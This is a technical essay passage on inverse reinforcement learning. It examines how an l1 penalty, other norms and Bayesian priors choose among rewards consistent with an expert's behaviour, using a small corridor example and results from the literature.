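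The code for the search also restricts rewards to between 0 and R_max, whereas the main problem allows negative rewards. In the corridor, this restriction makes the solver return (0, 0, 1) even without a penalty, so it returns the same reward for every λ below 3.

Some search over λ is hard to avoid because no single value suits all environments. The coefficients are sums over states, so they tend to grow as more states lead to the same place. In the corridor with several entrances, the coefficient of state 3 is 3 with one entrance, 5 with five and 12.5 with twenty. In Alger's example program, by contrast, λ is too large. The program runs the method on a 5 by 5 grid with a discount of 0.2, a reward bound of 1 and a penalty weight of 5. With a discount this low, the summed margins on this grid can't exceed about four times the l1 norm, whatever the reward. A weight of 5 is therefore past the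 point of collapse, and the exact solution is zero in all 25 cells.

### Tests on gridworlds

Ng and Russell first tried their method on a grid of the same size. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a later reimplementation by the GitHub user Shaz-5, gives the settings. The agent starts in the lower left cell and has to reach the upper right cell, where it stays. It can move in the four compass directions, but each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction. The learner knows the policy and the transition probabilities and has to recover the reward. On this grid the linear programme has 75 unknowns and 250 inequalities.

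*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides from an Indian Institute of Science course on Markov decision processes, shows the results for λ = 0 and λ = 1.05. The Gradient reproduces the original paper's figures and notes that the true reward is non-zero in only one cell and that the estimated reward becomes simpler as λ increases. Shaz-5's reimplementation also produced a reward close to the true one.

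This is the most favourable case for an l1 penalty, since the true reward has exactly the form that the penalty favours. The grid is symmetric about the diagonal from the start to the goal. In the cells on that diagonal, going up and going right are equally good under the true reward, so the expert's choice there has a margin of zero. The true reward therefore can't explain why the expert goes up rather than right in those cells, and they add nothing to its margin term.

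Ng and Russell used the l1 penalty only in the first of their three algorithms. In Fischer's account, their method for large state spaces makes the reward a weighted sum of features and limits each weight to between −1 and 1, without penalizing its size. The chosen reward may violate the optimality inequalities, but each violation counts double in the objective. Nothing in this version pushes a weight to exactly zero, so it has no particular tendency to produce a sparse reward.

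Zhu and colleagues ran their larger test on a 16 by 16 grid, where each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction. They solved the problem once, with λ = 2. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one, and its optimal policy matched the original in 94% of cells. The run took 1.65 seconds on a desktop processor, and they report that other IRL algorithms usually need minutes on problems of similar size.

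The speed result is the most solid. The similarity score is harder to interpret because adding a constant to every reward changes cosine similarity but not the ranking of policies. In the corridor, (0, 0, 1) and (−1, −1, 1) rank all policies identically and have a similarity of 0.58, while (0, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 1) rank some policies differently and have a higher similarity of 0.71.

Zhu and colleagues add that a random reward should have a similarity of about 0 to the true one, which is correct for rewards scattered evenly around zero. But their figure shows both rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1, and two random rewards drawn evenly from that range have a similarity of about 0.75 on average. How impressive 0.85 is therefore depends on whether they calculated it before or after the rescaling, and on how many cells of the true reward are close to zero.

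The test also can't isolate the effect of the penalty, because it gives results for only one value of λ. That would require results for the same grid at λ = 0 and at several values up to the collapse.

Better evidence comes from a comparison in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which studies experts who must obey constraints, such as a safety budget. Its method caps the l1 norm of the reward instead of subtracting a penalty, so the learner assigns reward where each unit gains the most. In the corridor, a cap of 1 gives (0, 0, 1), a cap of 2 gives (−1, 0, 1), and a cap of 3 gives (−1, −1, 1), the same three rewards that the penalty selects. A cap of 1.5 gives (−0.5, 0, 1), which the penalty produces only in the tie at λ = 2.

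The experiment used ten independent sets of demonstrations at each of four sample sizes, from 10 to 10,000 trajectories. Its measure of distance between the learned and true rewards ignores added constants, which avoids the problem with cosine similarity. The learned rewards were much closer to the true one with the l1 cap than with the alternative class of rewards, whether or not the learner took the limits on the expert's behaviour into account. The suggested explanation is that the l1 norm favours sparse rewards, which helped recover the true reward in that setting. A reward spread over many states would be a much harder test.

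## What changes with another norm or a Bayesian prior?

The penalised problem needs two numbers that the expert's behaviour doesn't supply, the penalty weight λ and the reward bound R_max. Komanduru and Honorio avoid both by turning the problem round. They require the expert's action to beat every rival by a margin of at least 1 in every state, and look for the smallest reward that achieves this:

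minimise ‖R‖₁ subject to (P_a1(i) − P_a(i))(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 1 for every state i and every rival action a

The zero reward has margins of zero, so the constraints exclude it. The required margin of 1 only sets the scale, since requiring 2 would double the solution. Apart from scale, the problem picks the reward whose smallest margin is largest relative to its l1 norm. The problem is still a linear programme, and Komanduru and Honorio describe it as a one-class support vector machine with an l1 norm in place of the usual l2 norm. They use the l1 norm for sparsity and because their guarantee for estimated transition probabilities relies on it.

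The new formulation has a solution only under strict separability. For the corridor expert who goes right, left and right, the penalised problem returns the zero reward or some other constant, while the new formulation has no solution. That is arguably better, because a solver failure is harder to misread than a reward of zeros.

### The smallest reward in the corridor

For the expert who always goes right, m2 = m1 + m3, so only the margins in states 1 and 3 can bind. Setting both to 1 leaves the rewards (c − ½, c, c + 1), where c is any number. Larger margins would only push the rewards further apart, which increases all three norms. What remains is to choose c, and each norm chooses differently:

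| Norm | Smallest reward | Its size | m1 | m3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | (−1/2, 0, 1) | 1.5 | 1/2 + 0 + 1/2 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| l2 | (−2/3, −1/6, 5/6) | 1.08 | 2/3 − 1/12 + 5/12 = 1 | 5/6 + 1/6 = 1 |
| l-infinity | (−3/4, −1/4, 3/4) | 0.75 | 3/4 − 1/8 + 3/8 = 1 | 3/4 + 1/4 = 1 |

The margin in state 2 is 2 in every row. Two of these rewards are rescaled versions of earlier ones. Doubling the l2 answer gives the maximum margin planning weights for the corridor, and multiplying the l-infinity answer by 4/3 gives (−1, −⅓, 1), the reward that maximises the smallest margin when R_max is 1.

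Komanduru and Honorio's l1 formulation gives the reward (−1/2, 0, 1). The penalised problem gives (−1, −1, 1), then (−1, 0, 1), then (0, 0, 1) as λ rises, and (−1/2, 0, 1) is only one of many tied solutions at exactly λ = 2. Komanduru and Honorio's version therefore places state 2's reward a third of the way from state 1's to state 3's, while the penalised version places it either halfway or level with state 1's. Both use the l1 norm, but the penalised version maximises the sum of the margins and Komanduru and Honorio's maximises the smallest margin, so choosing the l1 norm doesn't by itself determine the reward.

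### Each norm sets its own zero

The three answers in the table differ only by an added constant, so they rank all policies in the same order. The constant doesn't affect the margins, so minimizing the norm selects the constant that makes the reward smallest.

Raising every reward by the same small amount increases the absolute value of each positive reward and decreases that of each negative reward by that amount. The l1 norm therefore falls as long as more states have negative rewards than positive ones, and it stops falling when the median reward is zero. The l2 norm is smallest when the mean reward is zero, and the l-infinity norm is smallest when zero is halfway between the lowest and highest rewards.

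R_max can prevent this. For λ below 1, the penalised problem chooses (−1, −1, 1), whose median is −1. Adding 1 to every reward would lower the l1 norm from 3 to 2 but raise the reward in state 3 to 2, above R_max.

When more than half the states have the same reward, minimizing the l1 norm shifts the rewards so that this common value is zero. The zeros in a sparse reward then mean that those states are equally rewarding, which is weaker than saying that the expert doesn't care about them. The difference matters if the agent gets a choice that the model left out, such as earning nothing instead of entering the corridor at state 1. Under the l1 answer, V(1) is 0 and the agent is indifferent. V(1) is −1/3 under the l2 answer and −1/2 under the l-infinity answer, so in both cases the agent stays out. Adding ½ to each reward in the l1 answer would make it go in. The expert's behaviour inside the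 corridor doesn't favour any of these predictions over the others.

In other environments, the norm can change more than the reward's zero point. In the corridor with three entrances, where going right from any entrance leads to state 2, the smallest l1 norm is 2, and many rewards reach it. They all give the entrances 0, but state 2 can have any reward from 0 to 0.5, as long as the rewards of states 2 and 3 add up to 2. At 0, state 2 is no better than an entrance, and at 0.5 it is better, so these rewards rank some policies differently. The l2 norm gives a single reward, with −0.4 for each entrance, 0.1 for state 2 and 1.1 for state 3. It never produces a tie, because the average of two different rewards with equal l2 norm has a smaller norm and still meets every margin.

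### Comparing rewards by their smallest equivalent

The same idea helps measure how far a learned reward is from the true one. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out that l2 distance is misleading because a reward and a large multiple of it rank all policies identically but can be arbitrarily far apart, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

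Their measure first replaces each reward with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping and redistribution. It then divides each representative by its norm, which removes the scale, and takes the distance between the results. The representative can be the member of the group with the smallest norm. For the l2 norm, including versions that weight some steps more than others, they prove that exactly one such member exists. Skalse and Abate use this version for their scale of disagreement from 0 to 1, which gives upper and lower bounds on how much value an agent can lose by optimising one reward instead of the other.

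In the corridor, where rewards are on states, a simple version of the first step is to subtract the mean reward from each state's reward. This corrects the cosine similarities that looked wrong in the last section. The reward (0, 0, 1) now has a similarity of 1 to (−1, −1, 1), which ranks all policies the same way, and 0.87 to (−1, 0, 1), which ranks some policies differently.

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 distance measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states, to see how well each predicted the loss from optimising the wrong reward. Two earlier measures had correlations of 0.778 and 0.782 with this loss, and theirs had 0.856. Replacing l2 with l1 in the last two steps of their measure raised the correlation to 0.873. The version they tested standardises a reward with the values of a random policy, which is easier to compute than the smallest-norm equivalent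 reward, so the result supports standardising in general more than it supports any one norm.

The l1 norm can also make a reward easier to read. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) starts with a gridworld reward of 1 in the goal cell and adds shaping based on the distance to the goal, which creates a confusing pattern across the grid. Searching the equivalent rewards for one with a low l1 penalty recovers something close to the original. The designer already knows the reward in this case, so the penalty only affects how it is written down.

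### Penalties as prior beliefs

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over rewards that expresses what it believes before seeing the expert. It also needs a likelihood, the probability of the expert's recorded actions under each possible reward. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The most probable reward, known as the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate, therefore maximises the log-likelihood plus the log-prior, and the log-prior plays the part of a penalty:

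- A Laplace prior has a density proportional to exp(−|r|/b) for each reward r. Its logarithm over all states is −‖R‖₁/b plus a constant, which is an l1 penalty with λ = 1/b.
- A Gaussian prior centred on zero with standard deviation σ gives −‖R‖₂²/(2σ²), a squared l2 penalty.
- A uniform prior between −R_max and R_max is constant inside the bounds and zero outside, so it gives no penalty and only enforces the reward bound.

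Under the Laplace prior the average size of a reward is b, so choosing λ = 2 means believing that rewards are typically about ½ in size. Ramachandran and Amir recommend Gaussian or Laplace priors when most states have negligible rewards, and a Beta prior, which puts most of its weight near both ends of the range, for planning tasks with a few goal states. Under a Laplace prior, a reward has zero probability of being exactly zero. The zeros in the l1 solution come from reporting only the single most probable reward function.

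Ramachandran and Amir state, without giving the proof, that Ng and Russell's algorithm is the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior when the learner knows the expert's whole policy and that policy is optimal. The prior matches the l1 penalty exactly, but their Boltzmann likelihood matches Ng and Russell's summed margins less closely. Once the expert's action is already very likely, a wider gap between its Q-value and those of the other actions adds almost nothing to the log-likelihood, whereas the summed margins keep growing at the same rate.

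We can see the effect in the corridor by recording one step right in each state, setting β = 4 and using a Laplace prior with no reward bound:

| λ | Summed margins, R_max = 1 | Boltzmann likelihood, no bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (−1, −1, 1) | (−0.56, 0, 1.86) |
| 1.5 | (−1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.48) |
| 2.5 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.14) |
| above 3 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

With this β, the reward reaches zero at λ = 3 in both problems, but the Bayesian reward shrinks to zero gradually instead of dropping there from the bound. As λ approaches zero, the Bayesian reward grows without limit and its proportions approach those of (−1/2, 0, 1), because the least certain of the expert's choices comes to dominate the likelihood. So a vague Laplace prior leads to Komanduru and Honorio's answer, not the one from the summed margins.

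The choice of likelihood can matter even more. Qiao and Beling, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, use a Gaussian prior and a likelihood that is 1 if the observed actions are optimal and 0 otherwise. The MAP estimate is then the feasible reward closest to the prior's mean, which can be found by convex quadratic programming. But this likelihood is the same for every feasible reward, however wide its margin. If the prior's mean is zero, the most probable feasible rewards are those closest to zero, the degenerate reward. If the mean is (1, 0, 1), under which the corridor expert would be wrong to leave state 1, the nearest feasible reward is about (0.67, 0.17, 1.17), which makes the expert exactly indifferent in that state. To get a clear preference with a Gaussian prior, the learner has to require a margin separately or use a likelihood that increases with the margin.

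### One framework for earlier algorithms

In 2011, Choi and Kim showed that several well-known algorithms compute MAP estimates, if the likelihood can be any function of the form exp(βf). Here f measures how well a reward fits the recorded behaviour:

| Algorithm | What f measures | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's method for trajectories | the expert's value minus the best achievable value | uniform |
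| Maximum margin planning, without its loss function | the same difference, or its square | Gaussian |
| Syed and Schapire's game | the learner's lead over the expert on its worst feature | uniform |
| Policy matching | minus the squared difference between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities | uniform |
| Maximum entropy | the log-probability of the trajectories | uniform |

The first row is consistent with Ramachandran and Amir's Laplace prior because it describes a different one of Ng and Russell's three algorithms, which has no l1 penalty. Four of the five methods in the table use a uniform prior, so any preference among rewards that fit equally well comes from the bounds or the solver.

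Choi and Kim argue mainly against the posterior mean, the average of all rewards weighted by their posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean because the posterior often has several peaks, and the highest may not be typical. They also prove that the optimal policy for the mean reward minimizes the expected loss of value over the posterior. In their experiments with imperfect experts in random environments of 10 to 1,000 states, the mean had lower errors than Ng and Russell's algorithm in both the reward and the policy.

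Choi and Kim's counterexample has five states in a row and a discount of 0.9. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always sends it back to the first state. The true rewards are (0.1, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the first action is best everywhere. The learner sees the expert choose it in every state, knows the three middle rewards, and has to estimate the two at the ends, which lie between 0 and 1. Even with priors centred on the true values, the posterior mean makes the wrong action optimal in the first state, and with a uniform prior it does so in the first two states. The MAP estimate gives the right policy in both cases.

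If a step off either end leaves the agent where it is, the expert's policy is optimal only when the first reward is at most about 26% of the last. About 13% of the possible reward pairs satisfy this condition. The Boltzmann likelihood makes the other pairs less probable but doesn't exclude them, and there are so many that the posterior mean falls outside the feasible set.

The example is consistent with Ramachandran and Amir's theorem. The policy for the mean reward does best on average if the posterior is right, including its belief that the expert may have erred in some states. Someone confident that the expert is optimal should use a likelihood that expresses this confidence, which would give less weight to rewards under which the expert's actions aren't optimal. The example is better evidence that the mean is unreliable with little data than that the MAP estimate is generally right.

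Both estimates are still in use. *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies Choi and Kim's MAP method to attackers' behaviour. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) approximates the whole posterior, so the learner can choose either a policy that does well on average or one that avoids the worst plausible outcomes.

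### When a small reward error goes with a large loss

Choi and Kim also compared methods on gridworlds in which each move had a 30% chance of failing and going in a random direction. They divided a 24 by 24 grid into equal regions, gave each region a random weight and recorded 10 trajectories of 50 steps. They measured the l2 distance between the learned and true weights, and the value lost by following the learned reward. These are their averages over ten sets of trajectories:

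| Method | Weight error with 36, 144 and 576 regions | Value lost with 36, 144 and 576 regions |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 0.85, 1.26, 2.38 | 10.74, 16.32, 13.72 |
| Maximum entropy | 6.05, 11.98, 22.11 | 0.33, 0.60, 0.60 |
| MAP, uniform prior | 4.45, 8.46, 13.87 | 0.13, 0.57, 1.06 |
| MAP, Gaussian prior | 0.83, 1.30, 2.40 | 0.16, 0.45, 0.40 |

Maximum margin planning found a poor policy with weights close to the true ones, and maximum entropy found a good policy with weights far from them. Much of the error in maximum entropy's weights must come from their scale, which has no effect on the policy. With 36 regions, the true weight vector has a length of about 1.9, so a vector 6.05 away from it must be more than twice as long.

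The low weight error of maximum margin planning also needs careful interpretation. The true weights came from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, which is the prior that an l2 penalty implies, so the penalty keeps the learned weights in the right range even when the data provide little information. Weights in the right range aren't enough for a good policy. With a discount of 0.99, an agent that settles in a region worth 0.1 less per step than the best one loses about 10 in total. Choi and Kim attribute the method's poor policies to the small amount of data.

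The MAP estimate with a Gaussian prior did well on both measures, but it used the exact distribution that generated the weights. A test with the wrong prior would show more about real use, where nobody knows that distribution. We can get a hint from the uniform prior, which made the weight error several times larger while the value lost stayed around 1 or less, so on these grids the prior mattered much more for recovering the reward than for copying the expert.

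In a second test, on a small racetrack, even a reasonable prior left a visible error. One simulated expert driver gave reaching the goal a weight of 1 and high speed a weight of 0.1. The MAP estimate of the speed weight was 0.29 and the posterior mean was 0.32, both about three times the true value. The expert reached the goal in 20 steps, while the policy from the MAP estimate took 25 and the one from the posterior mean took 33, because both policies spent extra time driving fast on the track.

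### Choosing by maximum entropy

Maximum entropy methods choose a policy first and get the reward from it. Many feature weights can lead to policies with the expert's feature totals, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Among all the policies that match these totals, the method picks the one whose choices are most random, so that the learner doesn't assume any regularity the data don't show. To find this policy, the algorithm repeatedly computes a policy for the current weights, compares its totals with the expert's and raises the weights of the features that the expert collects more of. The final weights serve as the reward. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced the approach with a distribution over whole trajectories. When transitions are random, maximising the randomness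 of whole trajectories favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes, so later versions count only the randomness of the agent's choices (Gleave and Toyer, 2022).

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this is the same model as one economists use, in which people choose the best option after small random shocks to their preferences. No amount of data on states and actions can distinguish the two, although variation in behaviour comes from a taste for randomness in one and from influences the observer can't see in the other.

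Maximum entropy does not fully determine the reward, for two reasons. First, if the expert never errs, the likelihood has no maximum. In the corridor, multiplying (0, 0, 1) by ever larger numbers makes going right ever more probable, so the learner again needs a bound or a penalty. Second, even if the expert does err, rewards that differ only by potential shaping have the same likelihood. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that this ambiguity also remains when states and actions are continuous. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes the likelihood as flat in the shaping directions and adds a normalisation to pick one reward.

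Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, fill this gap by choosing, from all the rewards that fit the expert's policy, the one with the smallest l2 norm, weighted by how often the expert visits each state and action. They prove that this reward is unique. The choice again sets the zero, this time by making the reward average zero over the expert's visits. They call the result a canonical representative, and say that the expert's behaviour alone doesn't single it out.

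Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, note that there is no general agreement on which reward to select. They study rewards that may change over time and look for the one that changes least often. This is also a preference for sparsity, but it applies to the changes between time steps instead of the rewards themselves. Researchers usually minimise an l1 norm instead of a count of non-zero entries because the count is hard to minimise directly, but it isn't hard in this problem. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, extends each period for as long as one constant reward can explain the policy, and then starts a new period. They prove that this gives the fewest possible changes.

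## What can the penalty get wrong?

The l1-penalised problem always returns a reward under which the expert's policy is optimal, whatever the penalty weight λ, because the constraints require it. The reward can still rank the other policies wrongly, which matters when the environment changes. It can also make so many other policies tie with the expert's that an agent maximising it has no reason to copy the expert.

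### Preferences that no λ returns

In the corridor, everything that the expert's behaviour leaves open about the ranking of policies depends on one number. For any feasible reward that isn't constant, subtracting R1 from each entry and dividing by R3 − R1 doesn't change the ranking. State 1 then has a reward of 0, state 3 has a reward of 1, and state 2 has some reward p between −1 and 1. The upper limit holds because R3 is at least R2, and the lower limit holds because R1 is at most the average of R2 and R3.

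The value of p determines which risks the agent should take. Suppose an agent in state 2 can either stay there forever or pull a lever, which moves it permanently to state 3 with probability q and to state 1 otherwise. On the rescaled reward, staying is worth 2p and pulling the lever is worth p + q, so the agent should pull it only if q is greater than p. An expert with p = 0.8 would refuse a 60% chance of reaching state 3, but one with p = 0.5 would accept it.

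The solutions that the penalised problem returns as λ rises give only two values of p:

| λ | Reward returned | p |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | (−1, −1, 1) | 0 |
| between 1 and 2 | (−1, 0, 1) | 0.5 |
| between 2 and 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

When λ is exactly 1 or 2, several rewards tie, and a solver may return any p from 0 to 0.5 but no value outside that range.

The penalty can recover a true reward of (0, 0.5, 1) by luck, because doubling this reward and subtracting 1 gives (−1, 0, 1). But no λ returns (0, 0.8, 1) or any rescaled or shifted version of it. An expert with that true reward stays in state 2 when the lever has a 60% chance, and collects 1.6 in total. An agent that uses (−1, 0, 1) pulls the lever, which is worth only 1.4 under the true reward. An agent that uses (0, 0, 1) would pull it at any chance above zero.

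Suppose we again draw the three rewards from the same normal distribution and keep the draws for which always going right is optimal. A third of the experts then have p above 0.5, and another third have p below 0. For these two thirds, no λ gives the right ranking of policies, even if the solver breaks every tie in the best possible way.

The gap arises because a linear programme has its solutions at corners. In the corridor each reward ends up at −R_max, 0 or R_max, so state 2's reward cannot be four fifths of the way from state 1's to state 3's. Komanduru and Honorio's smallest reward, (−1/2, 0, 1), avoids the corners of the reward bound but always gives p = 1/3, so it is also wrong for nearly every expert.

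### When the way to state 3 closes

An expert with the true reward (0.2, 0, 1) has p = −0.25 and prefers state 1 to state 2. This preference doesn't affect its behaviour, because state 3 is worth reaching. At λ = 1.5 the learner infers (−1, 0, 1), which ranks state 2 above state 1.

Now block the way into state 3, so that going right from state 2 leaves the agent where it is. An agent that uses the learned reward goes to state 2 and stays there. Under the true reward it should do the opposite:

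| Policy in the blocked corridor | True value from state 1 | True value from state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Go to state 1 and stay | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Go to state 2 and stay | 0.2 | 0 |
| Flip a coin at every step | 0.3 | 0.1 |

By following the learned reward, the agent loses 0.2 from either starting point, which is half of what it could have earned from state 1 and all of what it could have earned from state 2. At λ = 2.5 the learned reward is (0, 0, 1), which is the same in states 1 and 2. With state 3 out of reach, every policy is optimal under this reward, and the agent's behaviour depends on how its planner breaks ties. If it flips a coin at every step, it loses 0.1. Values of λ below 1 also produce a tie, so no λ makes the agent prefer state 1.

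The guess at λ = 1.5 is reasonable, since two thirds of the random experts prefer state 2 to state 1, but the solver returns it as a definite preference without marking it as a guess. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make the same criticism of most reward-learning methods, which pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set, treat it as the true one and don't estimate how much value the agent may lose.

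Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the policy whose worst loss over the whole feasible set is smallest. If an agent starts in state 1 of the blocked corridor and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, moving to state 2 can lose up to 0.5, when the true reward is (0.5, 0, 1). Staying in state 1 can lose up to 1, when it is (0, 1, 1). The best policy by this standard is to walk back and forth between the two states, which never loses more than 1/3. Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for the task. In the original corridor it is zero, because copying the expert is optimal under every feasible reward.

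Larger experiments also show that a reward learned in one environment can transfer poorly. Villin and colleagues generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and experts who chose actions partly at random. To compare IRL with behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's choices directly, they trained each method on 100 trajectories from one environment and recorded its worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments. The worst loss was 0.18 for planning with the learned reward and 0.15 for the cloned policy. In a second set of environments, which differed from one another less evenly, the losses were 0.24 and 0.20.

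Their method had no l1 penalty, so the experiment tests the ambiguity, not the penalty's way of resolving it. The worst of 1,000 environments is also a harsh test. Still, the result weakens the usual argument that a reward transfers better than a policy. Villin and colleagues prove a bound on the loss. More demonstrations shrink only one part of the bound, and the rest comes from the combinations of weights that the training environment doesn't identify.

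### Explanations that disappear

In the blocked corridor the penalty went wrong only after the environment changed. It can also fail in the expert's own environment. Add a separate room with two states, A and B, and no door to the corridor. In either state the agent can choose to be in A or in B at the next step, and the expert always chooses B. With a discount of 0.5, V_B is 2R_B and V_A is R_A + R_B, so the margin is R_B − R_A in both states. The summed margins for the corridor and the room together are

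−2R1 − R2 + 3R3 − 2R_A + 2R_B

At λ = 1.5 the solver sets R_A to −1 and R_B to 1, which explains the expert's choice. At λ = 2.5 a unit of reward in the room adds 2 to the margins but 2.5 to the penalty, so the solver sets both rewards in the room to zero. The reward in state 3 stays nonzero because its coefficient, 3, is greater than λ. The solver still reports success because every constraint holds; the constraints only require R_B − R_A to be nonnegative.

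An agent with this reward walks to state 3 like the expert if it starts in the corridor, but it has no reason to prefer B if it starts in the room. Suppose the true reward is 0 in A and 1 in B, and the agent chooses at random. It then earns 0.5 instead of 1 if it starts in A, and 1.5 instead of 2 if it starts in B.

Ng and Russell's rule of taking λ just below the collapse makes this failure likely. When the room and the corridor are in one model, the rewards collapse at λ = 3, so the rule picks a value such as 2.99, which sets the room's rewards to zero. Applied to the room alone, the rule picks a value just below 2 and returns (−1, 1). The reward it gives the room therefore depends on what else is in the model. Adding entrances to the corridor makes this worse, because state 3's coefficient grows and the rule chooses an even larger λ.

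Komanduru and Honorio's version can't erase the room's reward, because it requires a margin of at least 1 in every state. Users of the penalised version can check for the problem by listing the states where the solution's smallest margin is zero. In the room at λ = 2.5, the list would include both states.

Ties like these may also explain part of the mismatch on the 16 by 16 grid of Zhu and colleagues, where the learned reward led to a different action from the expert's in 6% of the cells. This is an inference, and their experiment with a moving goal suggests a less serious cause. The learner placed the highest reward in the right cell every time, but the predicted actions again matched only 94% of the expert's. On an open grid, several routes to one goal can be equally short, so a planner with the right goal can still choose a different first step.

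### The same behaviour, described differently

The l1 norm adds up entries in a list, so it depends on how somebody has drawn up the list. Suppose state 3 contains a lamp that is on or off at random at each step, and the model records "state 3, lamp on" and "state 3, lamp off" as separate states. The expert ignores the lamp and always goes right. The coefficients of the summed margins change as follows:

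| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry for state 3 | −2 | −1 | 3 |
| Two entries for state 3 | −2 | −2 | 2 with lamp on, 2 with lamp off |

Splitting the state changes the inferred reward even though the expert and the corridor stay the same. The margin in state 3 now counts twice, which counts more heavily against a reward in state 2, and the gain from rewarding state 3 is divided between two entries, each with its own penalty. At λ = 1.5, the learner previously inferred that the reward in state 2 was halfway between those in states 1 and 3, but now infers that states 1 and 2 are equally bad. At λ = 2.5, it previously returned a reward in state 3, but now returns zero everywhere.

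If the reward is a weighted sum of features and the penalty applies to the weights, the chosen reward depends on the features and their units. For example, suppose the corridor has one feature that is 1 in states 2 and 3, and another that is 1 only in state 3. With weights w1 and w2, the reward is (0, w1, w1 + w2) and the summed margins are 2w1 + 3w2. If each weight must lie between -1 and 1, every λ below 2 gives the reward (0, 1, 2), so p is 0.5. When the penalty applied directly to the state rewards, λ had to be between 1 and 2 to produce this ranking.

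Suppose the first feature is a measurement, and somebody switches to a smaller unit, so that it reads 4 instead of 1. The reward becomes (0, 4w1, 4w1 + w2) and the summed margins become 8w1 + 3w2. Every λ below 3 now gives (0, 4, 5). This is (0, 0.8, 1) on another scale, so the change of unit alone has produced the reward that could not be reached before. Users of the lasso often rescale their features to a common spread to avoid this dependence on units. Rescaling makes results comparable, but the common spread is also a convention that the expert's behaviour does not support.

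Attaching rewards to actions changes what the learner carries into a new environment. With a separate reward for each action in each state, and margins measured as gaps between Q-values, the corridor's summed margins are

0.5 r(2, right) + 2.5 r(3, right) − r(1, left) − r(2, left) − r(3, left)

For λ between 1 and 2.5, the solver returns a reward of 1 for pressing "right" in state 3 and 0 for everything else. In the original corridor, this works as well as a reward for being in state 3, but not if the controls are swapped. An agent rewarded for being in state 3 then presses "left" to stay there. An agent rewarded for pressing "right" in state 3 moves to state 2, walks back and repeats. If the true reward is (0, 0, 1), the second agent's return from state 3 is 4/3, while the first agent's is 2.

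Potential shaping can also lower the l1 norm without changing behaviour. Written out for every state and action, the reward (0, 0, 1) has a norm of 2, because both actions in state 3 earn 1. The equivalent shaped reward, which only penalises going left, has a norm of 1.5. The margins are the same, so the penalised objective selects the shaped reward, which explains the expert's behaviour by a dislike of going left instead of a liking for state 3. If a learner attaches these penalties to the action labels and somebody then swaps the controls, the agent presses "right" all the way to state 1.

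An l1 penalty can also undo shaping when the original reward isn't sparse. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* tested a reward that favoured a diagonal path to the goal, and searching for a low l1 norm recovered something close to it, even after random shaping. Rewards learned from demonstrations or comparisons stayed noisy after the same treatment. The paper concludes that shaping can't account for this noise, which probably reflects errors in the learned rewards.

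This use of the penalty is much safer than its use in IRL, because the search chooses only among different ways of writing one set of preferences. In IRL, the penalty chooses among rewards that express different preferences, such as (0, 0.8, 1) and (0.2, 0, 1).

Other ways of choosing a reward also depend on the description. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a transferred reward has no definite value until somebody fixes a normalisation, such as the average reward in each state under some reference policy. Economists often normalise by giving one action a fixed reward. If we shape the corridor reward (0, 0, 1) so that going left earns zero everywhere, going right earns 0.5 in states 2 and 3 and zero in state 1. With the controls swapped, an agent with this reward leaves state 3 and ends up walking between states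 1 and 2. This normalisation transfers correctly only if the true reward for going left is zero.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* averages over a bounded part of the feasible set instead of picking one of its corners. For an optimal expert, this average is, up to scale and a constant, 1 for the action the expert takes in each state it visits and 0 for the other actions there. In a test on a grid with reversed arrow controls, the resulting policy tried to repeat the expert's actions, much as a copied policy would. In the corridor with swapped controls, it would press "right" and walk to state 1. Averaging avoids the arbitrary choice of a corner, but the averaged reward contains little information beyond the policy itself.

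### Why behaviour can't set λ

In ordinary regression, a researcher can choose a penalty weight by fitting the model to half of the data and testing its predictions on the other half. If the penalty is too small, the model fits noise and predicts badly, and if it is too large, the model misses real patterns. This test can't find the right λ when the expert is perfectly optimal and the environment is known. In the corridor, except for the ties at λ = 1 and λ = 2, the rewards for every λ below 3 make always going right the only optimal policy. These rewards and the tied ones all predict every new step the expert takes.

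Testing on held-out data can still rule out some large values of λ. In the two-state room, the learner can't predict that the expert chooses B when λ is above 2. Behaviour can therefore show that a penalty has removed an explanation, but it can't be used to choose among the values of λ that keep every explanation.

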